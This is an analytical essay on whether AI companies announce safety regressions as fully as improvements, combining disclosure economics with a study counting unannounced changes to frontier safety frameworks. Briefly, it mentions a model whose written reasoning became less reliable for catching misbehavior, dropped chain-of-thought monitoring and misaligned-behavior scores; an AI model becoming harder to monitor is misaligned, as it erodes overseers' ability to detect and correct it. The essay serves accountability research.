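# Do AI companies announce safety improvements more than safety rollbacks?

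## What counts as a safety regression, and where companies report changes

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish standing policies on how they will test for severe risks, a technical report with each new model, and rules on what customers may not do with their models. They revise all of these, sometimes several times a year, and some revisions strengthen a promise or protection while others weaken it. A safety regression is a change that weakens a commitment or safeguard, or worsens a measured safety result. The public usually hears of such a change first from the company that made it, which raises the question of whether companies report regressions as fully and as visibly as improvements.

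### Five kinds of bad news

The clearest kind of safety regression is a weakened written commitment. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to require itself to share its unredacted Risk Reports (periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose) with all staff who held regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, a change that did not affect how its models behave.

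A company loosens a safeguard when it weakens the protections themselves, such as classifiers that screen requests, limits on who gets access, or systems that monitor use. It can do this without changing its policies. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a change loosened or tightened a safeguard. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced a safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models. The new version hands such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic recorded the switch in the card's changelog, but readers cannot tell from that entry whether the new safeguard stops more or less than the old one.

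Another kind of regression is a worse test result, though whether a result counts as worse depends largely on the baseline. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was a "slight regression" from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior (roughly, acting against what its developers or users intend). It was an improvement over Mythos 5, the model it replaced. A company that wanted to report only good news could have published only the comparison with Mythos 5.

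Dropping a test is different because no score gets worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. OpenAI's stated reason was that recent models had saturated the tests, meaning that the models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. Retiring a test isn't strictly a regression, but it removes one way of noticing a later one.

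Last, an admitted gap is a shortfall in testing, safeguards or compliance that the developer itself reports. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four from the first year of its safety policy. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. An admitted gap need not involve any change, since the shortfall may have been there from the start. Counts of admitted gaps are also hard to interpret because they depend partly on how candid the developer is. A developer that reports no gaps may have had none or may not have disclosed them.

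### Where the changes appear

Companies make most of their written safety commitments in safety frameworks, their standing policies on severe risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies that publish one. Most of these policies define thresholds of dangerous capability, describe tests for whether a model has reached them, and set out what the company will do if it has, which in many cases includes halting deployment. All twelve contain some provision for updates. The main readers are regulators, auditors, researchers and, since California and the European Union imposed legal duties concerning these documents, lawyers.

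Companies differ widely in how they handle old versions of their frameworks. Anthropic keeps nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on one page, five with a redline, a copy marked to show every change from the previous version. By contrast, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could still be retrieved and found no account of what xAI, the developer of Grok, changed in any of its four revisions. Zhu had to take fourteen of the files from the Internet Archive. Companies replaced a file without changing its version label nine times. Most of these replacements fixed typos or links, but in one, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what its framework covers, which narrowed it to models that exceed the existing frontier.

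Even with a complete archive, readers have to compare the versions themselves. In *Side by Side Comparison of RSP Versions*, a forum user describes spending a little over an hour reading the versions of Anthropic's RSP and building a small website to line up their sections, which few people will do.

Developers disclose test results and admit gaps mainly in system cards, the reports they publish with each model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* mentions a card of more than 200 pages "as per usual", so it concentrates on what has changed. Outside institutes also read the cards, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how open and checkable the reporting was.

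Each card covers one model, so a reader looking for a regression has to compare the new card with the old one. But OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. Companies also edit cards after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the GPT-6 Astra card. An entry from September 22, 2026 records new values for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after the company found a misconfiguration. The entry omits the old values and the direction of the change.

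Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic describes its own as covering prohibited uses and extra requirements for high-risk uses. Business customers and their lawyers tend to read these policies most closely. A usage policy is usually a web page, and new text tends to replace the old, so earlier versions often survive only if someone outside the company has saved them. One such record, Zhu notes, is the nonprofit Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

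Release notes are short, dated entries about product changes, written for users and software developers. Old entries normally stay up, so they are a decent record of the changes the company chose to include. The launch post reaches far more people than any of the other documents, including journalists, customers and anyone who follows a link on launch day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers coding, science, speed and price before safety and alignment. Launch posts have little or no version history, because each new model gets a new post.

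### Disclosed, findable, prominent

People who argue over whether a company "hid" a change are often arguing about different things. One is whether the company disclosed the change at all. Publishing a revised safety framework almost always discloses what changed, since anyone with both versions can compare them. But if a developer runs a test and leaves out the score, readers can't recover it from what was published.

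Whether a reader can find the change from the company's own account is a separate matter. A revision account is the developer's statement of what changed between two versions, such as a changelog, a redline or an announcement post. Zhu asks whether someone who read that account and nothing else would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Only material changes count, meaning those that alter a commitment in at least one of six respects:

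- its scope
- the threshold or trigger that sets it off
- the party responsible
- its strength (from "must" down to "may")
- what the company will disclose
- the consequence that follows from a result

Rewording at the same strength does not count.

A change is announced if the account identifies it and its direction. Anthropic's entry on the 200 employees clearly meets this standard, since it gives the old rule and the new one. A change is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the class of commitments it belongs to, but leaves out the direction or the substance. A change is silent if the account names neither the commitment nor its class, even if it includes a catch-all line about "other edits". Zhu gives an example from OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. A footnote in the new version says that models derived from one below the company's "High" risk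 threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog for the revision mentions the footnote. Zhu's silent revision rate is the share of material changes that go unidentified. "Silent" describes the published record and implies nothing about why a change was left out.

The last consideration is prominence, or how easily an ordinary reader can find the bad news compared with the good. A company can disclose a regression and state its direction accurately, but still put it in a table on page 180. It can also report the regression prominently, as OpenAI did in *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary of seven points about GPT-6 Astra. The fifth point is that the model's monitorability had decreased, which means that overseers can rely less on its written reasoning to catch misbehavior. Most of the other points are improvements, but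 the decline has its own plainly worded heading on a page of ordinary length, so anyone who reads the whole page will see it.

### Microsoft's review interval

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised to hold an explicit discussion every six months of how the framework might need to improve. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) changed the interval to "at least every twelve months". This is a material weakening, though a small one, because it doubles the maximum gap between promised reviews.

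Microsoft disclosed the change to its review interval. The old and new texts are both public, and the sentences are easy to find in the section on updates. The new version's change log also has an item that may refer to this change, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". But the wording doesn't show whether reviews became more or less frequent, since "adjusting" could equally describe a move to a review every three months. A reader who remembered the old interval, and knew that the European Union's code of practice asks for an assessment at least every twelve months, could work out the direction, but the item includes neither fact. The item may not even refer to the review interval, because the 2026 text also adds a promise to publish material revisions within 30 days, which "update cadence" could describe too.

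So the change is disclosed but only partially announced, though the classification was a close call. Zhu first coded the change as announced, then moved it to partially announced after a language model re-coded the data three times and its code differed from the original each time.

The first item on Microsoft's list, "Adding harmful manipulation and loss of control as tracked high-risk capabilities", makes the direction of the change clear. The commitment is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Microsoft is still researching how to test for either risk and has set no thresholds for them. Another item again uses "adjusting", this time for how often the company repeats its in-depth assessments of a model. The old rule required a new assessment at least once every six months, while the new one requires it whenever the deployed model's risk profile materially changes, which could be sooner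 than six months or never.

One changelog is too little evidence of a pattern. Microsoft kept its commitment to screen models for early signs of dangerous capability at least every six months, and it added a round of screening after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The changelog omits the extra round, so at least one improvement also went unannounced. Within the document, good news also gets little extra prominence. The changelog is on the last page, and the good news about newly tracked risks is on that same page, one line higher.

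### Weaker text, weaker practice, and fair corrections

None of this shows that Microsoft now reviews its framework less often. A written commitment sets a minimum, and a company can lower it without changing what it does. Microsoft's 2025 text listed automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, among the kinds of monitoring the company used where appropriate. The 2026 text doesn't mention it. Microsoft may have stopped this monitoring, or an editor may have cut the mention to tidy up a long paragraph, and it's impossible to tell which by comparing the two documents.

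In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require a pause. Every company has that freedom without a written policy. When a commitment weakens, outsiders lose the ability to hold the company to it, whatever the company then does. A company can also fall short of a strict commitment while it is still in force. The late evaluations and incomplete tests that Anthropic admitted to in 2024 happened under the stricter text.

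Some loosening is also a sensible correction. After missing its three-month testing deadline by three days, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the delay had produced better tests and that a tight schedule leads to rushed ones. This is reasonable, since a rushed test can miss what a model is able to do and so give false reassurance, but models now have twice as long to gain abilities between tests. OpenAI's decision to retire some prompt-injection tests was also reasonable but had a drawback. A test that every recent model passes is little help in judging which is best, but it could still catch a future model that got worse.

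Other cases are harder to judge, even when the company clearly announces the change. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026 and publicly explained why, so Zhu codes the change as announced. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company mainly justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do and one company's restraint has a limited effect. Readers who reject that argument can still agree that Anthropic announced the change.

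## Why a company might stay silent, and when silence gives it away

Anthropic publicly explained why it dropped its pause commitment, while Microsoft's changelog didn't make clear whether its reviews had become less frequent. Whether a company gains by staying silent about a regression depends on how readers interpret the silence. Economists showed in the early 1980s that under certain conditions it gains nothing, because readers assume the worst. Those conditions are strict, and safety reporting by AI companies often doesn't meet them.

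### When readers assume the worst

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) considers a seller who knows how good a product is and can choose how much to reveal, but cannot lie. Suppose the product is a box that buyers can see holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller has said, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

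Economists call this unravelling. For example, suppose a company tests a model and gets a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and every score is equally likely. The company wants readers to rate the model as highly as possible. It can publish the score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

If no company published, readers would assume every model had the average score, 0.5. Every company with a score above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once they did, the companies still silent would average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would gain by publishing too. The silent group's average would then fall to 0.125, and so on down to zero.

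The same argument can be written as an equation. Let t be the score below which companies stay silent. Readers who know this estimate a silent company's score at t/2, the average of the scores from 0 to t. A company that scores exactly t must do equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so t = t/2, which is true only if t is zero. Every company therefore publishes except one with the worst possible score, which has nothing to gain or lose by publishing.

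In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product. Milgrom notes that the proof assumes the buyer can check each reported fact and also the claim "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card can rarely check that last claim, because they don't have a list of the tests the company ran.

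Grossman's version is similarly limited to facts that are easy to communicate and verify, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world tells the patient very little, because nobody has defined "best". A developer's claim to have released its safest model yet has the same problem. A claim that the model resisted 97 of 100 specified attacks is better, but it helps only if someone outside the company can run the attacks.

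The argument holds even without a long relationship between buyer and seller. Grossman assumed that the two had never dealt with each other before and never would again, which gives the seller the most reason to mislead. Reputation would add to the pressure to disclose. So if AI companies do stay silent about regressions, at least one of the other assumptions must be false.

### Tests that may never have been run

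Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain this well. Dye's answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information. Smith works through this argument in a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

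Suppose the company holds a result with probability q, and a company without one has no way to prove it. Two kinds of company are now silent. Some have no result (probability 1 − q), and readers would put their models at 0.5 on average. Others have a result below t (probability q × t), with an average of t/2. Readers can't tell them apart, so their estimate for any silent company is the weighted average:

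((1 − q)/2 + qt²/2) / ((1 − q) + qt)

A company that scores exactly t must again do equally well by publishing or staying silent. Setting the estimate equal to t and multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

Unravelling now stops partway. By the same formula, the share of silent companies that are withholding a bad result is 1 − √(1 − q).

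| Chance that the company holds a result | It stays silent below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

In the last row, a 1% chance that the company never ran the test is enough to let it hide the worst 9% of results. Readers lose less information than that might suggest, because they know that most silent companies are hiding something and mark all of them down to 0.09.

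This model fits AI test results quite well. A score can be missing from a system card because it was bad, because the company ran out of time, or because it had retired the test, as OpenAI did with two tests of prompt injection. Smith suggests that the model suits drug and biotech firms, whose clinical trials produce checkable results at times that outsiders can't predict. Tests for dangerous capabilities are similar. Companies are also more likely to have results for some tests than for others. If a developer has published a score on the same test for its last three models, readers can be nearly certain that it has one for the fourth, and leaving it out would look bad. Retiring the test brings the doubt back, even when the company has a good reason, so readers may be unable to tell that company from one with a bad score.

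Smith also shows that when results follow a bell curve, the probability of disclosure depends only on q, not on how good readers expect the results to be or how widely the results vary. A developer with a reputation for safe models would therefore be no more likely than other developers to publish a given test, because readers expect more of its models and a mediocre score would disappoint them.

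### When candor has a price

Publishing a result may hurt a company even if everyone knows the company has it. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modeled this in 1983. Let c be the loss from publishing, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as the score. A company that scores t gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when t = 2c. If c is 0.1, companies that score below 0.2 stay silent, and if c is 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

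The main result that *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) takes from Verrecchia's paper is that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing. It also describes Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls as the information gets more precise, because withholding precise information harms a firm more. A safety score with wide error bars is therefore easier to leave out than one with narrow error bars.

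Adding another table to a PDF takes almost no effort, so the risks that matter for AI companies are legal and competitive. A plaintiff or regulator can quote an admitted shortfall. Explaining in detail how a safeguard fails can help an attacker, and explaining in detail how it works can help a rival.

These costs don't all discourage the same kind of news. Smith mentions a frequent criticism of Verrecchia's model, which is that it treats the cost of disclosure as the same whatever the news. Legal risk surely varies with the news. It mainly discourages bad news, since a good score gives nobody much to sue over. Competition, though, can discourage good news. Smith separates good news that hurts rivals, such as progress on a technology they lack, from good news that helps them, such as evidence of strong demand for a product they all sell. Firms readily publish the first kind and tend to keep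 the second to themselves. Publishing a safety technique that any competitor could copy from the description would therefore hurt the company, even though the technique is an improvement.

If the cost is high enough, companies stay silent even about above-average results. At c = 0.3, for example, they withhold results up to 0.6. This never happens in Dye's model, where the threshold is always below the average. That difference could help an outsider tell the two explanations apart.

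Smith also concludes that a company facing a publishing cost would prefer, before it sees any results, to commit never to publish. Readers' estimates are right on average whatever the company does, so publishing only adds the cost. The company could make this commitment through a standing policy of not reporting some category of test, and readers could then infer nothing about a particular model from the missing results. Such a policy might benefit the company, but it would harm everyone who could have used the results.

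### Readers who take silence as average

So far every reader has drawn the right conclusion from silence. Now suppose that a share λ of them don't, and put any silent company at 0.5. The rest still reason correctly and put it at t/2. If the company cares about the average opinion of all its readers, a company that scores exactly t does equally well either way when

t = λ/2 + (1 − λ)t/2

which rearranges to t = λ/(1 + λ). If half of readers are naive, companies stay silent below 0.33. If all of them are, every company with a below-average score stays silent. Just one naive reader in ten gives a threshold of 0.09, the same as a 1% chance that the company never ran the test.

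This is the most plausible explanation for silence about written commitments. The old and new versions of a framework are usually both public, so the information clearly exists. If all readers compared them, or trusted someone else who had, leaving a weakened commitment out of the changelog would gain the company nothing. But few readers do, and someone who reads only the changelog has no particular reason to suspect that other commitments have changed.

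The relevant λ depends on whose opinion the company cares about. It may be close to zero for a regulator whose staff read every draft, and close to one for customers who see only the launch post.

Other readers may understand silence but not care. Suppose safety news affects the opinion of only a share a of the audience. At the threshold t, publishing then gains the company a × t/2 and still costs c, so t = 2c/a. With a cost of 0.05, companies stay silent below 0.1 if the whole audience cares, and below 0.4 if only a quarter does.

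Readers also have limited time. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can absorb only k facts out of a larger number, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favorable ones. Buyers who understand this assume that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported.

If a company has 20 independent safety scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishes only the best five in a launch post, those five will average about 0.86 and the other fifteen about 0.38. A skeptical reader who knows there were 20 scores can correctly infer the overall average of 0.5, but a reader who takes the five as typical will be far too optimistic. So whether a launch post full of good news misleads readers depends on whether they know roughly how many scores the company had to choose from.

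### Do people discount silence?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a simple laboratory game. Senders held private information and chose whether to reveal it, and receivers had to act on what they were or weren't told. The experimenters also asked both sides about their beliefs. If unravelling worked, senders would have revealed nearly everything.

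Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had left out, so senders benefited from staying silent.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". A buyer of apples gets feedback when they open the box, but someone who reads an AI company's changelog usually gets none, because nobody later lists what it left out. Most readers of safety documents are therefore close to the conditions in which the experiment found too little skepticism. Regulators and full-time analysts may do better, since they see many revisions and sometimes learn what an earlier account omitted.

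The evidence from markets is less direct. In several of the studies Smith lists, outsiders knew that a firm had the information, and the firm withheld it anyway. Firms redacted contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator. They withheld results for individual business segments, which their own accounting systems record. On conference calls, managers sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts, locations and times. Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation in these cases, since the firm clearly has the information. These studies show that firms withhold information, but they don't show whether investors mark them down enough for it.

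There is some evidence on whether users reward fuller reporting about AI models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models that anyone can download. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The researchers counted governance-related keywords in each card as a measure of its depth and found essentially no relationship with downloads, which explained less than 1% of the variation. Depth varied more by developer, with Meta's and Google's cards tending to contain more safety terms and those for Alibaba's Qwen models fewer.

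Chae and colleagues conclude that demand isn't driving documentation. If users assumed the worst about models with thin cards, and cared, those models would probably lose downloads. But a keyword count is a crude measure, and a long card can be full of boilerplate. The sample also includes only models that were already popular, which could hide a penalty that kept badly documented models from becoming popular. The result doesn't distinguish users who assume a model with a thin card is average from users who would download it whatever the card said. This distinction may not matter much to a company deciding what to publish, because neither group gives it a reason to publish bad news.

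### Changelogs and the people who write them

All these models treat a company as one person who knows everything the company knows and chooses what to reveal. In a real company, different people may edit different parts of a policy, and the person who writes the changelog may not have seen every edit. Zhu interprets the record of framework revisions using two ideas from sociology that start from this kind of division of work.

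Diane Vaughan's account of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger relies on what she called structural secrecy. Specialization keeps any one part of an organization from seeing all of the organization's deviations, even if no one hides anything. In the same way, the people who write a changelog would record the changes they intended and miss the rest. Some kinds of change would go unrecorded far more often than others, but this would not depend on whether a change made the company look better or worse.

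John Meyer and Brian Rowan described what is usually called decoupling, in which an organization maintains a formal structure for outsiders to see while its actual work proceeds more or less separately. Such an organization would tend to describe the safety measures it adds and say less about the ones it loosens, making unfavorable changes harder to see. This can happen without a plan to deceive, because staff may regard the changelog as a place to present the policy at its best.

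Zhu finds some support for both structural secrecy and decoupling. The accounts often name a broad theme but omit the individual commitments that changed under it, as structural secrecy would lead us to expect. But they also do not fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and Zhu argues that this difference fits decoupling and not structural secrecy.

That argument seems a little hasty. A new safety measure often has a name, a team and somebody who wants to announce it, while a weakening can be as small as two words cut from a long sentence. If weakenings tend to be smaller and more scattered, changelog writers will miss more of them than of strengthenings, even if nobody is trying to display anything. Zhu comes close to this point in allowing that changelog writers may simply champion the new measures. Leaving out more weakenings than strengthenings is evidence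 of display, but it can't settle the matter unless the two kinds of change are otherwise alike.

Structural secrecy also complicates Dye's model. A company that didn't notice a change can't report it, just as a company that never ran a test can't report the score. If readers know that companies often miss changes, they have less reason to be suspicious of any one omission. A company that does notice a weakening can then deliberately leave it out with less risk of suspicion.

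### Reasons to report bad news anyway

Companies do volunteer bad news. OpenAI gave a fall in monitorability its own heading on launch day, and Anthropic called its own model a slight regression. Ordinary firms do this too. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that fitted a disclosure model to real forecasts and found that such models can't account for how often managers forecast bad news. Smith thinks this is because the standard models assume managers care only about today's share price. Managers who expect to still be in the job next year also consider their reputation, lawsuits and customers.

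In Dye's model, a reputation for publishing everything has a measurable value. When there is a 90% chance that a company holds a result, readers rate every silent company at 0.24, including those with nothing to report. If readers trusted a company to publish everything, they would rate it at 0.5 when it had nothing to report. It could retire a test or miss a deadline without readers assuming the worst. Publishing a bad score is one of the few ways to earn that trust, because a company that published only good scores would look the same as one that was hiding its bad ones.

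Fear of exposure works in a slightly unexpected way. Suppose there is some chance r that a withheld score comes out anyway, through an employee, an archive or an outside test. If the only consequence is that readers learn the score, exposure doesn't deter the company at all, because it ends up exactly where publishing would have left it. What deters it is the additional loss of trust from being caught, d. Putting both into the model with naive readers gives

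t = (λ − 2rd/(1 − r)) / (1 + λ)

If half of readers are naive and there is no risk of exposure, companies stay silent below a threshold of 0.33. A one-in-five chance of exposure, with a loss of trust worth 0.5, lowers the threshold to 0.17. Outside scrutiny lowers the threshold only if people hold a leak against the company.

Concern about liability can lead a company to stay silent or to disclose. Plaintiffs can quote an admission, but silence can be worse for the company if the problem later causes harm and it turns out to have known. Smith lists fear of litigation over late disclosure among managers' reasons for releasing bad news. Where the law penalizes misleading statements, a company takes on more risk if it publishes a glowing summary and leaves out the result that contradicts it.

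A developer also has a practical reason to disclose the change, because customers may need to know. A business that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior will add other checks if it learns that the reasoning has become less reliable. If the developer keeps quiet, the business finds out from an accident, and the developer probably loses the customer.

### What each explanation predicts

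If silence protects companies because readers can't tell whether a result exists, scores should be missing mostly from new or occasional tests, and rarely from tests the company has reported for several models in a row. When outsiders later run an omitted test, the scores should usually be below average. Bad results should also follow a test's retirement more often than chance would suggest, though a single case would prove very little.

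If companies stayed silent because publishing could harm them, the pattern would be more mixed. They would omit some good news, especially about techniques that rivals could copy. They would also publish some bad news late, once publishing it would do less harm, for instance after they had fixed a vulnerability or replaced the model that had it.

If companies are instead relying on inattention, the tilt toward good news should be greatest where comparing takes the most effort and the audience is least expert, and it should shrink after an outside group starts publishing comparisons. Milgrom's result about limited space predicts a similar tilt within a single release, with the launch post more favorable than the summary and the summary more favorable than the full system card. It predicts this even if all readers are skeptical, so a favorable launch post alone is weak evidence that a company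 is exploiting its readers.

Structural secrecy and decoupling are the hardest to tell apart. The best test would compare weakenings and strengthenings of similar size, in similar parts of the document. If the changelog omitted both equally often, structural secrecy could explain the record. Unannounced improvements, such as the extra round of screening that Microsoft added and didn't list, also support structural secrecy, because a company trying to look good would have mentioned them. If the changelog omitted weakenings more often, decoupling or deliberate silence would be more likely. Telling those two apart would take internal evidence, such as an earlier draft of the changelog that included a weakening the published version left out.

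## Measuring how much of a revision goes unannounced

Testing these explanations requires counting the changes companies made and how many of those changes they disclosed to readers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind each published a new version, which allowed an early comparison. Some commitments in the new versions were weaker or vaguer, with no clear justification. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that the companies' internal practice may not have changed, and that some of the original commitments may have been poorly calibrated. But without a changelog or stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening.

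Two companies' revisions are too few to support a general estimate. In September 2026, Zhu extended the comparison to most of the public record and also checked whether the company had told readers about each change.

### From twelve frameworks to 710 commitments

Seven of the twelve companies have published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks, making nineteen revisions in all. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment. Anthropic published redlines for five of the other seven. Zhu treated those five as fully disclosed and traced one of them separately as a check. The remaining two are early revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

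Four of the twelve traced revisions are by xAI and have no published account to check. The silent revision rate is therefore based on the other eight, which come from six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

Zhu counted individual commitments, meaning any statement in which the company commits itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". A plain present-tense description of what the company does counts as a firm commitment, because policy documents usually state standing practice that way. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage in the new version that covers the same thing and recorded whether it was unchanged, stronger or weaker. A commitment with no such passage counted as relocated if it had moved to a companion document or to a section of non-binding recommendations, and otherwise as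 removed. Zhu then searched the new version for commitments with no predecessor and counted these as additions. The twelve revisions produced 710 records, many of them for commitments that had not changed.

A change counts only if it is material. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the list defines what the commitment covers, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not. A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

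The last step is to read the company's account of the revision and decide whether it announces each material change, partially announces it or is silent. Only the company's own publications count, so a comment that an employee makes in a personal capacity does not. The two rates are then:

strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

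The difference between them is the share of changes that the company partially announced.

### Google DeepMind's 2025 revision

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, replacing version 2.0. It described three updates in an 863-word blog post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The company said it had added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, expanded its approach to models that might resist human control, and "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds.

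Zhu found 32 material changes between the two versions. The post announced 8 of them, partially announced 11 and did not mention 13. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as unannounced, which gives (13 + 11) / 32, or 0.75. The lenient rate counts only the 13 unmentioned changes, which gives 13 / 32, or 0.41.

The post has a section on the new manipulation threshold, so readers can easily learn about it. A partially announced change is harder to spot. In the old version, one threshold referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates. Readers of the post would know that the company had revised its threshold definitions, but after reading "sharpened" they would hardly expect one of them to have become vaguer. Zhu's rules give this change partial credit because the post names the right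 class of commitments, even though it misleads readers about the direction of the change.

Readers cannot use the post to find changes it does not mention. For example, the new framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", but Flynn and colleagues did not mention the councils.

Of the same 32 changes, 17 weakened, removed or relocated existing commitments, 7 strengthened them and 8 added new ones. Google DeepMind announced eight changes in its post, all of them strengthenings or additions, so someone who relied on the post would not have learned of any of the 17.

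### Results for all eight revisions

Across the eight revisions, Zhu counted 392 material changes. The companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and were silent on 118. The unannounced share is therefore 64% (252 changes) on the strict reading, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% (118 changes) on the lenient reading, which excludes them. The table below gives the figures for each revision. In its last two columns, "not fully announced" means silent or partially announced, and weakenings include removals and relocations.

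| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakenings not fully announced | Strengthenings not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
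| Microsoft, February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| Meta, April 2026 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Naver, July 2026 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |

On the strict reading, only Google DeepMind's 2026 revision has a rate below 50%. The lenient rates vary much more, from 11% to 62%. Microsoft has the highest rate on both readings, but its total of 21 changes is the smallest, so recoding two or three of them could move its rates by about 10 to 14 points.

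The 64% figure excludes xAI's four revisions, in which Zhu found 88 material changes. If these changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Excluding them lets a company stay out of the statistic by publishing nothing.

Some subjects went unannounced more often than others. The strict rate was 78% for changes to governance, such as who reviews a decision, and 46% for changes to which risks a company tests for. This is roughly what one would expect if companies like to announce new risk categories but don't think to mention committee changes. But there were few changes in each subject, and Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences.

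The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law on these frameworks took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Each group mixes different companies, so the increase can't show that the law made accounts worse, but there is also no sign that they improved.

### Most changes to existing commitments weakened them

Zhu could include xAI when measuring the direction of change, because that comparison doesn't require a company's account of its revision. Companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%. (The paper's tables differ by one on how many existing commitments Google DeepMind changed in 2025, which makes no practical difference.) The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, so no single company is responsible for it.

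The 75% is easy to overinterpret because it leaves out the 173 new commitments companies added. If every addition counts as an improvement, weakenings are 48% of all material changes, slightly fewer than improvements. A simple count also gives every commitment the same weight, whether it is an obligation to pause development or a promise to hold a meeting.

Two of the coding rules also raise the share. First, commitments that were strengthened in some ways and weakened in others count as weakened, and excluding them lowers the share to 70%. Second, a commitment that already says "must" can easily be reworded to be less binding but not more, so frameworks full of firm statements would tend to show more weakenings than strengthenings even if editors changed the wording at random.

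Other readers who compared versions mostly agree about the direction of the changes. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The panel did not count individual changes.

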